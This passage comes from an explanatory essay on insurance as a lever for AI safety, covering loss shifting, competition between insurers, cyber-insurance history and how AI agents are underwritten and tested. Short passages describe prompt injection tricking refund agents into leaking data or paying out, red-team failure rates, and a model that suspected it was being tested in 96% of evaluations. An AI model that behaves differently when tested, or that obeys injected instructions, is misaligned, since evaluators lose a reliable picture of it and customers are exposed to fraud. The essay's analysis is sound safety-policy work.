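Higher prices don't help an insurer that fears the losses too much to sell cover. Trout notes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, affordable terrorism cover was so hard to find that the government required insurers to offer it.

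### Paying less without preventing harm

An insurer can also increase its profit by loss shifting, which lowers what it pays but leaves the harm with its customers or their victims. Avraham and Porat think that insurers often do this, and that people often mistake it for prevention. One of their examples is a hidden policy clause that removes cover for careless behaviour. Customers might take more care if they knew about the clause, but those who don't will behave as before and discover after an accident that the insurer won't pay.

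Employment insurance shows the difference. It covers companies against claims by their workers, including discrimination claims. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh, whose work is discussed by Trout and by Avraham and Porat, found that these insurers mostly coach employers on how to avoid being sued. For example, when the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a "supervisor" in harassment cases, insurers advised employers on how to benefit from the change. Talesh describes a service that "leans more toward making claims defensible" than toward ending discrimination.

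AI hiring software could produce the same result. Suppose a company's tool unfairly rejects applicants, doing $1 million of expected harm a year, of which the insurer expects to pay $200,000 in claims. A bias audit costs $80,000 and halves both the harm and the claims, for a net saving to the insurer of $20,000. Forcing applicants into private arbitration costs $10,000 and halves the claims without reducing the harm, for a net saving of $90,000. With arbitration in place, expected claims are $100,000, and the audit would cut them by $50,000, which is less than it costs. So loss shifting can remove an insurer's financial reason to prevent harm.

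Trout calls this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and favours clearer and stricter liability because it leaves less room for legal manoeuvre. Under the usual negligence rule, a company is liable only if it was careless, and in practice courts judge carelessness largely by what the rest of the industry does. Trout points out that a dominant insurer may therefore dislike safety research that raises the industry's standards, because its existing clients would look careless by comparison.

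Some insurers make little effort to prevent losses. Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays when somebody sues a company's leaders over how they ran it. Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, found that D&O insurers didn't monitor companies during the policy, though in theory they should, and didn't manage the legal costs once a claim arrived. Part of their explanation is that managers buy the insurance for their own benefit, while stricter supervision would benefit shareholders. *Failed Governance* (2018), a comment on Baker and Griffith's book on the subject, notes their finding that premiums also didn't vary with risk.

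*Changing Guards* (Verstein 2022) instead argues that the insurer can ignore bad management because it expects to recover its losses from the same client in later years. Verstein proposes making companies change D&O insurers regularly. If this explanation is right, a long relationship between an insurer and an AI company could make the insurer less strict, even though it would also give the insurer more time to learn how the company's systems fail.

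Avraham and Porat add that advice from a D&O insurer can hurt its client in court, since a director who knew about a danger is easier to blame for ignoring it. A safety test of an AI agent might have the same drawback, because the report would help a victim's lawyers if the agent later did what the testers had warned about. The insurer might also be liable itself, because American courts can hold an insurer responsible for safety work it has taken over from a client.

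Medical malpractice insurance is the clearest case of risk and profit rising together. In 2003 Texas capped the damages that patients could win for pain and other non-economic harm. According to research that Avraham and Porat cite, malpractice insurers collected $4.40 in premiums for every dollar they paid out before the cap, and $24.90 afterwards. Premiums fell, but much more slowly than payouts, and hospitals made more avoidable errors. Avraham and Porat suspect that insurers lobby for such caps partly because the caps raise long-term risk. They may be right, but lower payouts alone would give insurers enough reason to lobby.

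### Insurance that attracts kidnappers

Companies buy kidnap and ransom insurance for employees who travel to dangerous places, and the insurer pays the ransom if someone kidnaps one of them. Most moral hazard involves a policyholder who becomes careless, but the worry here is that kidnappers have more reason to try if they expect an insurer to pay.

*Third Party Moral Hazard* (2019) describes this problem in many kinds of insurance, from car liability to life insurance. The usual remedy for moral hazard, making the policyholder pay part of the loss, doesn't work here. It may make the policyholder more careful, but a kidnapper doesn't care who pays the ransom. Ransomware insurance raises the same worry about hackers.

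Avraham and Porat argue that insurers benefit from a cycle in which ransoms encourage kidnappings and kidnappings sell insurance. They find it puzzling that insurers put so much effort into negotiating ransoms and so little into preventing kidnappings. But many policies become void if the client reveals them to the kidnappers, which shows that insurers also try to limit the problem. Anja Shortland, who has studied the market in detail, argues that kidnap insurers work together much like a cartel to keep ransoms from getting too high. Avraham and Porat conjecture in reply that insurers also keep ransoms from getting too low, but they offer little evidence for it.

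Some countries ban ransom insurance. Trout says there is anecdotal evidence that bans reduced kidnapping, and that insurers have worked hard to contain the problem where the insurance is legal. With only a few insurers in the market, each has a reason to hold ransoms down, because a large payment today is likely to make its own next case more expensive.

An AI agent that can pay refunds could attract fraudsters in a similar way. If insured shops stopped contesting small false claims, tricking their agents would become more profitable. An insurer covering thousands of these shops would soon notice the cost and probably want better fraud checks.

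### Would insurers raise risk on purpose?

Most of the evidence so far shows insurers neglecting risk or moving its cost onto others. Avraham and Porat think insurers may also resist technology that makes the world safer. Their main example is the driverless car, which they cite forecasts as saying would cut fatal crashes by 90% and shrink car insurance, the industry's largest line, by 60% by 2050. When General Motors asked for rule changes in 2018 to put fully autonomous cars on the road, the insurers' safety institute, the IIHS, objected to leaving out features such as high-beam headlights, which Avraham and Porat say a car steering by radar and laser does not need.

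This is weak evidence that insurers want more crashes. The same institute campaigned for airbags and antilock brakes, and people who care about road safety could easily be nervous about a new kind of car. Avraham and Porat argue, however, that insurers favored airbags because they preferred the predictable loss of writing off a car after its airbags had gone off to unpredictable injury claims. They say this is also why insurers gave seat belts only lukewarm support. Even if that is true, insurers fought for years for a device that saved tens of thousands of lives.

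The example does show that AI adoption can reduce insurers' business. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that AI may shrink traditional lines such as car insurance while creating new demand for insurance covering AI agents and cyberattacks. A start-up that sells only AI insurance gains from nearly any adoption, but a company that earns most of its money from car insurance might prefer human drivers to stay on the road for longer.

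Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two more law professors, doubt that insurers do much to reduce risk, but Trout cites them as disputing that insurers deliberately increase it. In the argument Trout takes from them, insurers can profit from changes in total losses that they foresee, and the easiest way to cause such a change is to reduce a particular risk.

As in the renewal example, premiums rise later than claims. An insurer that deliberately raised risk would therefore pay more in claims first and benefit only later, if at all. It would also share the benefit with other insurers. With a tenth of the market, it could expect to sell only about a tenth of the extra policies.

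For AI, neglect by insurers is a more realistic worry than a deliberate effort to raise risk. A deliberate effort would take a lot of patience and cooperation, while an insurer that skips an inspection saves money immediately and needs no one else's help.

### Frequent errors and rare disasters

Insurers are most likely to tolerate small, frequent AI errors, such as chatbots that misquote prices. The buyers are often small businesses that will pay extra for certainty, and frequent mistakes remind them why they need cover. The claims are too predictable to threaten the insurer's survival, and inspecting every small client costs a lot compared with its premium.

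Evidence from pollution insurance partly supports this. In the studies that Trout reviews, insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms more careless and at best improved their behaviour slightly. Insurance for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm.

That fits Avraham and Porat's exception for extreme losses. An insurer that covers a disaster at a large AI company could lose years of profit in a day, and regulators may take control of an insurer that runs short of money. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. AIUC advertises AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, so even the largest might not get that much attention from the insurers that back them.

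The exception applies only if the insurer has to pay. If its policies exclude AI disasters, its profit depends on whether customers keep using AI afterwards. Building owners still needed insurance after September 11, but Japan shut down nearly all its reactors after Fukushima. Suppose a faulty AI agent emptied accounts at several banks, and the banks kept their agents but wanted cover. An insurer that had excluded the original loss could profit by selling them new policies at higher prices. If governments instead ordered every bank to switch its agents off, the insurer would lose those customers, so it has a financial reason to help prevent disasters that would lead to such an order.

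## How competition between insurers affects safety checks

An insurer that has good reason to prevent accidents still has to compete for customers. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect this competition to reward insurers that find cheap safeguards, but an insurer can also win business by charging less or asking fewer questions. In a new line of insurance, where nobody knows the right price, this is often easier than finding cheap safeguards.

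### Why new entrants ask so little

According to Trout, insurers prefer to enter a new market by selling small or limited policies and waiting for claims data, without doing much to model the risk beforehand. In a competitive market, they may also underprice policies to win customers and collect data faster than their rivals.

Suppose an insurer starts covering AI agents at small firms. Each policy costs it $10,000 a year in claims and expenses, but it charges only $8,000. It sells 500 policies and loses $1 million in the first year. When these one-year policies expire, the insurer can use what it has learned to raise the price to $11,500. If 400 clients renew, it makes a profit of $600,000 a year and recovers its loss within two more years.

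Inspecting every client's agent at $3,000 each would have cost $1.5 million, more than the insurer lost by underpricing. Inspections might have prevented some accidents, but they would also have put off buyers who could get cover elsewhere by filling in a short form. They also would not have shown how often agents fail in practice, which the insurer learns mostly from claims. It can therefore make sense for the insurer to wait for claims instead of inspecting, though the people harmed in those accidents bear part of the burden.

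Low premiums also leave little money for checks. Trout puts typical cyber insurance premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a company with a $1 million limit would pay between $500 and $5,000 a year. AIUC's certification of an AI developer costs five or six figures.

Trout notes that insurers often charge more for new risks at first because they are unsure what they are covering, even as competition for customers pushes prices down. Insurers can correct a wrong price the next year only if claims arrive quickly. If job applicants sue over a hiring tool five years after it rejected them, the insurer may have sold five years of policies at the wrong price. Some scholars suspect that underwriters, the staff who price policies, knowingly undercharge for slow claims like these because their successors will be the ones in charge when the claims arrive. Insurers tend to refuse to cover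 disasters that could bankrupt them, because waiting for data is too dangerous.

### The cheapest quote

A company's broker usually collects quotes from several insurers. Suppose the company's true expected loss is $10,000 a year, and five insurers estimate it at $7,000, $8,500, $10,000, $11,500 and $13,000. The average estimate is correct. But if each insurer charges what it expects to pay, the company will buy from the one that estimated $7,000, and that insurer will lose an average of $3,000 a year before expenses. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse with more bidders, because the lowest of twenty estimates is usually further below the true figure than the lowest of five.

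The most optimistic insurer also tends to win the most dangerous clients. For one careful and one careless shop from the adverse selection example, an insurer that relies on a short form quotes $7,000 each, while a rival that inspects them quotes the careful shop $4,000 and the careless shop $10,000. The careful shop goes to the rival, and the careless shop goes to the insurer that didn't inspect.

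This should eventually hurt insurers that skip checks, which supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's view of competition. Until then, the careless shop pays $3,000 less than its risk justifies and has little reason to improve. New insurers may also keep entering the market and making the same mistake. The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* describes most kinds of American property and casualty insurance, which includes liability cover, as easy to enter and highly competitive.

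### Making a client safer for a rival

Competition can also discourage insurers from reducing risk, even when they know how. Trout, drawing on Abraham and Schwarcz, argues that once an insurer has paid to make its clients safer, a rival can offer those clients a lower premium and benefit from their reduced risk.

Suppose an insurer spends $60,000 rebuilding the controls on a bank's AI agent, which cuts the bank's expected loss from $100,000 to $60,000 a year. Over three years the insurer would save $120,000 in claims, twice what it spent. But at the first renewal, a rival that spent nothing can base its price on the new expected loss of $60,000. The first insurer must then either match that price and stop gaining from the improvement, or lose the bank. Either way, it recovers only $40,000 of the $60,000 it spent. An insurer that expects this will pay only for safeguards that recover their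 cost within about a year.

The bank could pay for the work itself, since it would keep the lower premium even if it switched insurers. But insurers would have to notice the improvement and charge less for it. This arrangement also doesn't help with research into which safeguards work, because rivals can copy the findings for free. The car insurer that monitored its customers' driving avoided part of this problem by keeping their scores secret. An AI insurer would find secrecy harder if its clients used their test results to reassure their own customers, as Kvist and Dattani want them to.

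There is some evidence that insurers without competitors invest more in reducing losses. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance to support this view, which is one reason Trout wants a single specialised insurer for the largest AI risks.

### Soft and hard markets

Insurance markets tend to alternate between periods of cheap, loose cover and periods of expensive, strict cover. In a soft market, insurers have plenty of money and compete aggressively for clients, so prices fall. An insurer that insists on an inspection may lose the client to one that doesn't. When claims turn out higher than expected, some insurers leave and prices rise, much as they do after a disaster. In this hard market, clients have to accept conditions they would have refused a year or two earlier. High prices restore profits, which attract competitors, and the market softens again.

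This underwriting cycle affects safety as well as price. Trout argues that insurers may have less incentive to prevent losses in a soft market, and more money and leverage to prevent them in a hard one. With a new technology, insurers are likely to demand the least while adoption is growing fast and claims are few, and to become strict only after clients or the public have suffered serious losses. The cycle is weaker where a few insurers dominate, as in American nuclear insurance.

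### What governments hoped for from cyber insurance

The closest test of these ideas is cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell residents when somebody had stolen their personal information. People who learned about breaches began to sue, and insurers began to cover the lawsuits. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes what the American government hoped would happen next.

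In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials and companies expected insurers to use claims data to learn which defences worked and to give discounts to clients that adopted them, much as fire insurers encourage sprinklers. Insurers could also change their policies every year, while a regulation could take many years to pass. AIUC's founders make a similar argument about AI.

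The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff, professors of insurance law and cybersecurity policy, find that it did little to make clients more secure. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, in which they asked whether a company encrypted its data, kept its software up to date and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully answer yes to every question and still be easy to attack, for example because it had encrypted its data badly or left some old accounts protected only by a password.

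Insurers learned so little from the questionnaires that most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A hospital that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a similar hospital that didn't. Competition helped keep this practice in place. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff report that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting their clients, although more accurate methods existed. They also expect brokers and clients to press AI insurers for light checks.

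### The ransomware shock

In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose much faster than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many clients. They also had more power to demand better security, because companies could no longer easily find a cheaper policy elsewhere.

Multi-factor authentication is the best-known result. Many insurers now require it, and some refuse to cover companies without it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard, but dates their influence to the 2010s, before the worst ransomware losses. How much insurers contributed is unclear, because companies had other good reasons to adopt it. Still, a firm that has to turn on a useful control to get insurance is probably safer than it was, even if it pays no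 less than a firm with weaker security. Trout similarly argues that insurers covering AI can refuse clients that lack a basic protection even when they can't price each client's risk accurately.

Insurers often didn't know which protections to demand. Attackers change their methods, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. Companies also had no general duty to report attacks that didn't expose personal data. In 2022, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government.

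*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It quotes an underwriter who rebuilt an insurer's approach to ransomware after the 2020 losses and admitted that the new version came "from my understanding and not from real data". The study helps explain why insurers knew so little about what caused their claims, even after paying thousands of them.

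### Why insurers didn't see the evidence

After a cyberattack, the company affected usually hires a lawyer, and the lawyer hires technical investigators to find out what happened. This matters because American courts often let a company withhold work done to help its lawyer advise it. If the company had hired the investigators directly, someone suing it could more easily obtain their report and use it to show that the company had been careless.

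Schwarcz and colleagues found that, to preserve this protection, lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend better defences, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. Insurers almost never receive anything written, and one compared the result to a game of telephone. They get a phone call in which the lawyer answers factual questions, or sometimes a slide presentation they are not allowed to photograph.

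The insurer has a reason not to demand the investigation's findings, even though it usually pays for both the investigation and the lawyer. It also pays if somebody sues its client, and a leaked report could make that lawsuit more expensive. Keeping the report secret shifts losses to victims when it stops them from proving their claims. It also deprives the insurer of information it could use to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and colleagues think the lawyers exaggerate the benefit of secrecy, because most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit.

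Several interviewees said insurers were also afraid of losing business if they asked for more. If only one insurer required clients to hand over investigators' reports, it alone would lose sales, while rivals might eventually copy any security rules it developed. Some insurers also didn't ask for the reports because they didn't know how to use them. One interviewee said most insurers could not understand the reports, although the few with technical staff found them valuable.

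The interviews took place around the start of 2022, when cyber cover was hard to get and insurers were beginning to change their practices. One foreign insurer had refused to pay a claim until it saw the report. Another had drafted a policy that would require clients to share every report, but was not yet promoting it. A third talked to clients after paying their claims, hoping they would then speak more freely. They often didn't, perhaps because the insurer sometimes declined to renew their policies afterwards.

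### Profitable without safer clients

Trout views cyber insurers' record more favourably, based on their loss ratios (the share of premiums they pay out in claims). Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had an unusually bad year.

According to Trout, two worldwide cyberattacks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused insured losses of $60 million and $3 billion respectively. Yet American cyber insurers' loss ratio that year was 32.4%, lower than in previous years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Even among insurers that sold the largest and most complicated policies, only about one in twenty had a loss ratio above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and the worst-hit usually recovered within a year or two. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion,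 again without a large rise in premiums.

Cyber insurers' 32.4% loss ratio is low partly because other insurers faced claims for much of the loss from NotPetya. Losses under property policies don't count towards the ratio. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for the attack under its property policies, equal to nearly half of the $3 billion, and was still arguing with its insurers years later.

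Trout also disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about the ransomware years. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and points out that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. The pandemic probably made matters worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic began.

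Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on the central point more than it may seem. Trout says that cyber insurers have priced the market as a whole fairly well, but concedes that this is little evidence that they price each client accurately. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices may keep insurers solvent. These claims are compatible because an insurer needs its prices to be right only on average.

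Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar companies, charges each $20,000 a year and pays an average of $10,000 per company in claims. Its loss ratio is a healthy 50%. One client could reduce its expected claims by $8,000 a year by spending $5,000 a year on better security. If the insurer sets prices by revenue and industry, the client's premium won't change, so the client won't spend the money unless doing so also prevents at least $5,000 a year in uninsured losses. The insurer stays profitable without the improvement. It could pay for the improvement itself, but then a rival might take the client.

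Exclusions and low limits on the worst losses also protected cyber insurers' profits, as Trout acknowledges. Given how much cyber insurers have paid, Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* is very unlikely to be right that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance. Its claim that cyber insurers have repeatedly set the wrong price while learning, often draining their reserves, is more plausible.

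Crude prices may still reduce harm by leading companies to use less AI. Trout argues that if premiums rise with the size of a company's operations and the danger of its industry, companies will take the expected harm into account when deciding how widely to use AI. A hospital might use an AI agent in two departments instead of ten. It would have fewer accidents, but only because it used less AI, whereas AI insurers promise both safety and fast adoption.

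### How insurers are selling AI cover in 2026

Insurers are currently strict about which AI losses they cover, but many ask little about how their clients use AI. More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026), though some have not started using them. Other insurers have left their policies unchanged and are waiting. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market with no clear standard, in which most insurers' policies don't mention AI.

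A policy that doesn't mention AI can be the least strict form of AI insurance, because the insurer may have to pay for an AI accident without having asked about the risk or charged for it. The trade publication Insurance Insider, in *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*, warns that such risks are building up in liability insurance, as cyber risks once did in policies not written with hacking in mind. Merck's property claim shows how expensive such unplanned coverage can become. CSIS adds that insurers generally can't see which models their clients use or whether the safeguards they describe exist.

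Insurance written specifically for AI is stricter. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, told Hinton (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026) that these policies are usually narrow and have rather low limits. They mostly cover frequent, modest losses. Trout says insurers enter new markets with similar caution. Some sellers, such as AIUC, go further than cyber insurers did at a similar stage and tie cover to technical tests or certification.

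AI insurers can't simply reuse the security checklist that cyber insurers developed after ransomware attacks. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them, or 92%. For example, multi-factor authentication can confirm who is using an AI agent, but not whether a refund the agent approved is correct. Kenneally has a commercial interest in finding that insurers need new evidence, and public incident databases miss many failures, but the refund example is convincing.

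Demand for AI insurance may still be too weak for insurers to require many safety checks. Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, thinks businesses may need to see real losses before they pay for it (Snape 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). The broker Lockton has warned that AI agents making transactions on their own could lead insurers to assess and price clients differently (Snape 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*). If insurers wait for large losses before making those changes, they will repeat what happened with ransomware.

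Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, and they value the cyber insurance business at $16.5 billion in the United States alone. They may well be right, but cyber insurance reached that size without reliably rewarding clients for better security. On the Institute for Law & AI's blog, Trout asks whether independent checks on AI will turn into box-ticking. Competition makes that a real danger, because a developer that dislikes a demanding audit can look for an insurer that accepts an easier one. Until expensive claims arrive, the insurer that accepts the easier audit may well be more profitable.

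## What insurers can measure and require of AI systems

A demanding audit of an AI agent has to go well beyond the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on. Insurers that sell affirmative AI cover, which explicitly covers AI losses, promise to pay for failures that few insurers have ever paid for. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such insurers might decide whom to cover, what to charge and when to pay. Its lead author and several co-authors work for AIUC, and much of what it describes is proposed rather than common practice.

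### From application to claim

Suppose a company that sells an AI customer-service agent to online shops applies for a policy. The steps in this example follow Trout and colleagues, but the figures are invented.

The insurer first asks what the agent can do without a person's approval, who at the company answers for its mistakes, and what records the company keeps. One quick check is the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from strangers, seeing private data, and sending information out or making important changes. An agent with all three is dangerous because a stranger's message could trick it into leaking data or paying out money. This agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds. The insurer could insist that a person approve the larger refunds.

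Next come the tests. Performance evaluations put the agent through realistic conversations and count how often it fails. In red teaming, testers attack the agent deliberately to find out how bad a failure could get. The insurer then has a rough idea of how likely a loss is and how large it might be, and can put both into a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

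Severity is the cost of a typical loss, and exposure is how much the client uses the AI. The next two terms adjust the price for the agent's design and the client's industry. The last term adds a charge for accumulation risk, the chance that one failure causes claims from many policyholders at once.

Say the agent handles 2 million conversations a year, and in tests it makes a costly mistake in one of every 1,000. At that rate, it would make 2,000 costly mistakes a year. If 2% of them lead to a claim, and the average claim costs $1,000, the expected loss is $40,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.9 because a person approves large refunds, by 1 because the clients are shops and not banks, and by 1.25 for accumulation risk. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $50,000. The formula leaves out the insurer's expenses, so the real price would be higher.

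The tests measure only one of those numbers, the rate of mistakes, and not the share of mistakes that will lead to claims. If that share were 8% instead of 2%, the premium should be $200,000. Flo and Rudolf, who spent a month exploring an AI insurance start-up before deciding against it, warn that the size of a loss depends almost entirely on the circumstances rather than on the AI. They planned to insure AI lawyers by showing that the AI made mistakes about as often as human lawyers do, then using insurers' existing records of claims against humans. This is a good way around the problem where such records exist. But copies of one AI model, unlike human lawyers, might all start making the same mistake on the same day.

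If the insurer offers a policy, it can require the company to repeat the tests every quarter, keep logs of what the agent says and does, and fix the faults that testers find. If the company doesn't comply, the insurer can raise the premium or decline to renew.

Eight months later, the agent starts promising refunds that the shops don't allow, and the shops demand $300,000 from the company. The logs record what the agent promised, but the insurer may also need to know why it did so. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that originate in the underlying AI model, because a fault in the model could affect thousands of clients. The insurer's staff might look for the cause by giving the same prompts to the model without the company's additions and checking the company's own instructions and documents for errors. These tests won't always identify the cause, since a model can respond differently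 to the same prompt. If the insurer attributes the loss to the model, the company has to pay the shops itself.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

CSIS describes a small market in which the highest coverage limits range from $25 million per client at Armilla to $50 million at AIUC. Armilla's policies cover AI that performs badly, invents facts or breaks regulations. Before offering coverage, Armilla examines a system's architecture, training data, controls and intended use.

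The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re agrees on a target with the client, such as a maximum error rate, and pays if the AI misses it. In one case, it evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring its performance. An agreed target makes claims much easier to settle, but the insurance only covers failures that the target measures. For example, a hiring tool could be as accurate as promised overall and still treat one group of applicants unfairly.

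Testudo, which launched its product in January 2026, insures medium and large businesses that use generative AI. It pays when somebody brings a legal claim against the client during the policy period.

Two established insurers have adapted their ordinary business to AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters require clients to answer questions about how they manage AI before getting cover. AXA XL's cyber policies cover some generative AI losses, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a shop that just uses ChatGPT would not qualify.

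Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reports that the cyber insurer Cowbell began selling small businesses cover in November for AI agent losses that fall outside standard policies. According to Hinton, a start-up called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every agent a client runs, blocking bad actions before they happen, and covering the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would then have both the means and a reason to stop an accident in progress, although the $10 million it has raised would not pay for many large accidents.

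Few buyers will face a thorough assessment. An insurance professional quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* says insurers are starting to consider whether clients have AI policies, data controls and staff training. The professional could not confirm that AI governance is yet a standard or decisive part of insurers' decisions.

### What an AIUC-1 certificate is worth

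AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Its requirements are fairly specific. To reduce invented facts, for example, it requires citations that users can follow and filters that check an agent's answers against source documents. Trout and colleagues compare this with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which does not mention invented facts. A framework from the American standards agency NIST does mention them, but its safeguards are voluntary.

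In the certification process described by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group with its own AI standard, AIUC helps the company fill any gaps, then tests its agent for invented facts, data leaks, harmful output and unsafe use of other software. It also tries prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. AIUC therefore helps fix the systems that clients pay it to test. An independent audit follows the tests. The British standards company BSI carries out part of that audit, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

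How well an agent must perform is less clear. Trout and colleagues write that it must reach set scores in the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist put more weight on disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer could each decide whether the results were good enough for them.

If tests showed that the customer-service agent's mistakes had fallen from one in 1,000 conversations to one in 10,000, the formula would cut its premium from $50,000 to $5,000. Insurers are unlikely to trust a test enough to give such a large discount. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers' prices vary by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. Goldman reported only that systems that pass AIUC-1 "could get better terms".

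A 25% discount would save this company $12,500 a year. Since certification costs five or six figures a year, the discount might not cover it. The company would probably buy the certificate anyway if it helped win a bank as a customer. This supports AIUC's argument that certification can increase adoption. But the company then has a stronger financial reason to pass the tests than to prevent accidents that the tests miss.

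Some models also suspect that they are being tested, which makes test results a weaker guide to how they will behave with real customers. In a UK AI Security Institute evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96% of cases.

### Do insured systems fail less often?

Kvist says AIUC's first round of testing sometimes finds failure rates as high as 25% for certain attacks, and that fixes often reduce failure rates by 90%. If the figures are right, many companies are selling agents with faults they could easily have fixed.

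However, these are AIUC's own results, and they come from tests rather than insurance claims. The fixes may also work better against the attacks AIUC tried than against new ones. The podcast's host raised this problem, citing a paper in which human attackers got past essentially every defence they faced. Kvist answered that AIUC adds new attacks to its quarterly tests, and that deciding when a system is safe enough is a matter of judgement. A company could also pay for the same tests and fixes without buying insurance.

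Trout and colleagues look for evidence in older kinds of insurance. They divide the largest American cyber insurers into four groups by loss ratio and find that the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. They think the best insurers were choosing clients more carefully and making them safer. That may be true, but sorting insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the top and bottom groups, even if luck explains part of it. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging higher premiums.

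They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and by 250% across the economy. Here too, insurers may have turned away the firms with the worst security, which would make the comparison less convincing.

Anaesthesia is an example of how insurers can help prevent accidents. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists studied claims together to find out what was killing patients, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got premium discounts of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances probably helped, but people can clearly learn from claims records how to prevent accidents. Insurers had to share their records for this, and an AI insurer may want to keep its data from rivals.

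No one seems to have published a comparison of claims from insured AI systems and similar uninsured ones. Even an insurer with good records would struggle to find out whether its tests reduce claims. Suppose testing halves a client's yearly chance of a claim, from 5% to 2.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the insurer would need about 900 tested clients and 900 untested ones. It would also have to pick the tested clients at random, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer.

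### What clients know and insurers don't

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. CSIS reports that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. The association explained that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little information about it when they sell policies, so an insurer may not know whether a client uses AI.

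Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, according to Trout and colleagues. In a separate survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature" and underwriters try to pick the better clients. Still, they probably have too little information to pick that well.

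Clients that look alike on an application form can have very different risks. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from AI models of similar ability, they got far more text from some models than from others. Trout and colleagues think the developers' safeguards explain most of the difference. An insurer that charged those developers the same price would risk adverse selection. A technical test helps only if the client gives the testers enough access and doesn't change the system much afterwards.

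### Too little claims history

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and Flo and Rudolf found that the industry treats claims history as the best kind of evidence. But AI has very little claims history. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. The record consists largely of deepfakes and copyright disputes, so it won't help an insurer price cover for a furniture shop's AI refund agent.

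The shop's agent may be unsafe even though the shop doesn't appear in the record. Dattani thinks many companies absorb small AI losses without telling their insurers. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) reports that public incident reports probably misrepresent how common different harms are, because some are much more likely to be reported than others. Most of the incidents in its sample hurt people who had not used the AI system.

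*Visible to the Court* (2026) compares an incident database with American federal court opinions and finds a different mix of problems in each. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance account for about 15% of incidents, while similar topics account for under 5% of opinions. Insurers also pay for settlements reached without a court opinion, so their payouts can't be predicted from these figures alone. But insurers would be badly wrong to assume that every kind of incident is equally likely to become a claim.

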